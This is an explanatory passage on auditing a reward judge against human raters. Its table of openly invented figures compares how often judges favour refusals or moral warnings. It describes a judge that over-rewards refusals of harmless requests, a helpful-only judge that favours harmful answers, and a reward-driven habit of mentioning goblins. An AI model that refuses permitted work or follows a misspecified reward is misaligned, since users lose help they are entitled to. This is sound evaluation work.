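A refusal can never match an answer in content, so the human baseline matters most for pairs that contain one of each. Raters who did not write the requests are the fairer comparison because they are third parties, like the judge. Votes from people who did write the requests show what users want. For harmful requests, the audit also needs trained raters who consider the people an answer could hurt.

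The table below uses invented figures for a current judge and a possible helpful-only replacement. It shows how often each picks the cautious response, leaving out ties. The numbers in brackets convert the difference from people into reward, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

gap = ln(p_judge / (1 − p_judge)) − ln(p_people / (1 − p_people)).

| Pair | People | Current judge | Helpful-only judge |
|---|---|---|---|
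| Harmless request: refusal or answer | 12% | 30% (+1.15) | 14% (+0.18) |
| Harmless request: answer with or without a moral warning | 45% | 48% (+0.12) | 41% (−0.16) |
| Harmful request: refusal or harmful answer | 88% | 90% (+0.20) | 76% (−0.84) |

The current judge is too lenient towards refusals of harmless requests. The helpful-only judge mostly corrects that, but it picks the harmful answer twice as often as people do. A developer with these results could use the helpful-only judge for harmless requests and keep the current one for harmful requests. Without the last row, the audit would have made the helpful-only judge look like a clear improvement.

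With 400 pairs in each row, the 18-point gap in the first row would be clear, but the 3-point gap for warnings could easily be chance. Detecting a 3-point gap with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 4,300 pairs, if the judge's and people's choices are treated as independent samples. Three human ratings for each of the 1,200 pairs in the smaller audit would cost about $3,600 at a dollar per rating.

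The audit should continue during training, because the student may start to write responses unlike those in the original test. OpenAI audited the reward behind its models' habit of mentioning goblins by comparing scores for responses with and without the creatures, but only after the habit had spread. A developer could regularly make the same comparison for refusals and warnings, using the student's latest responses.
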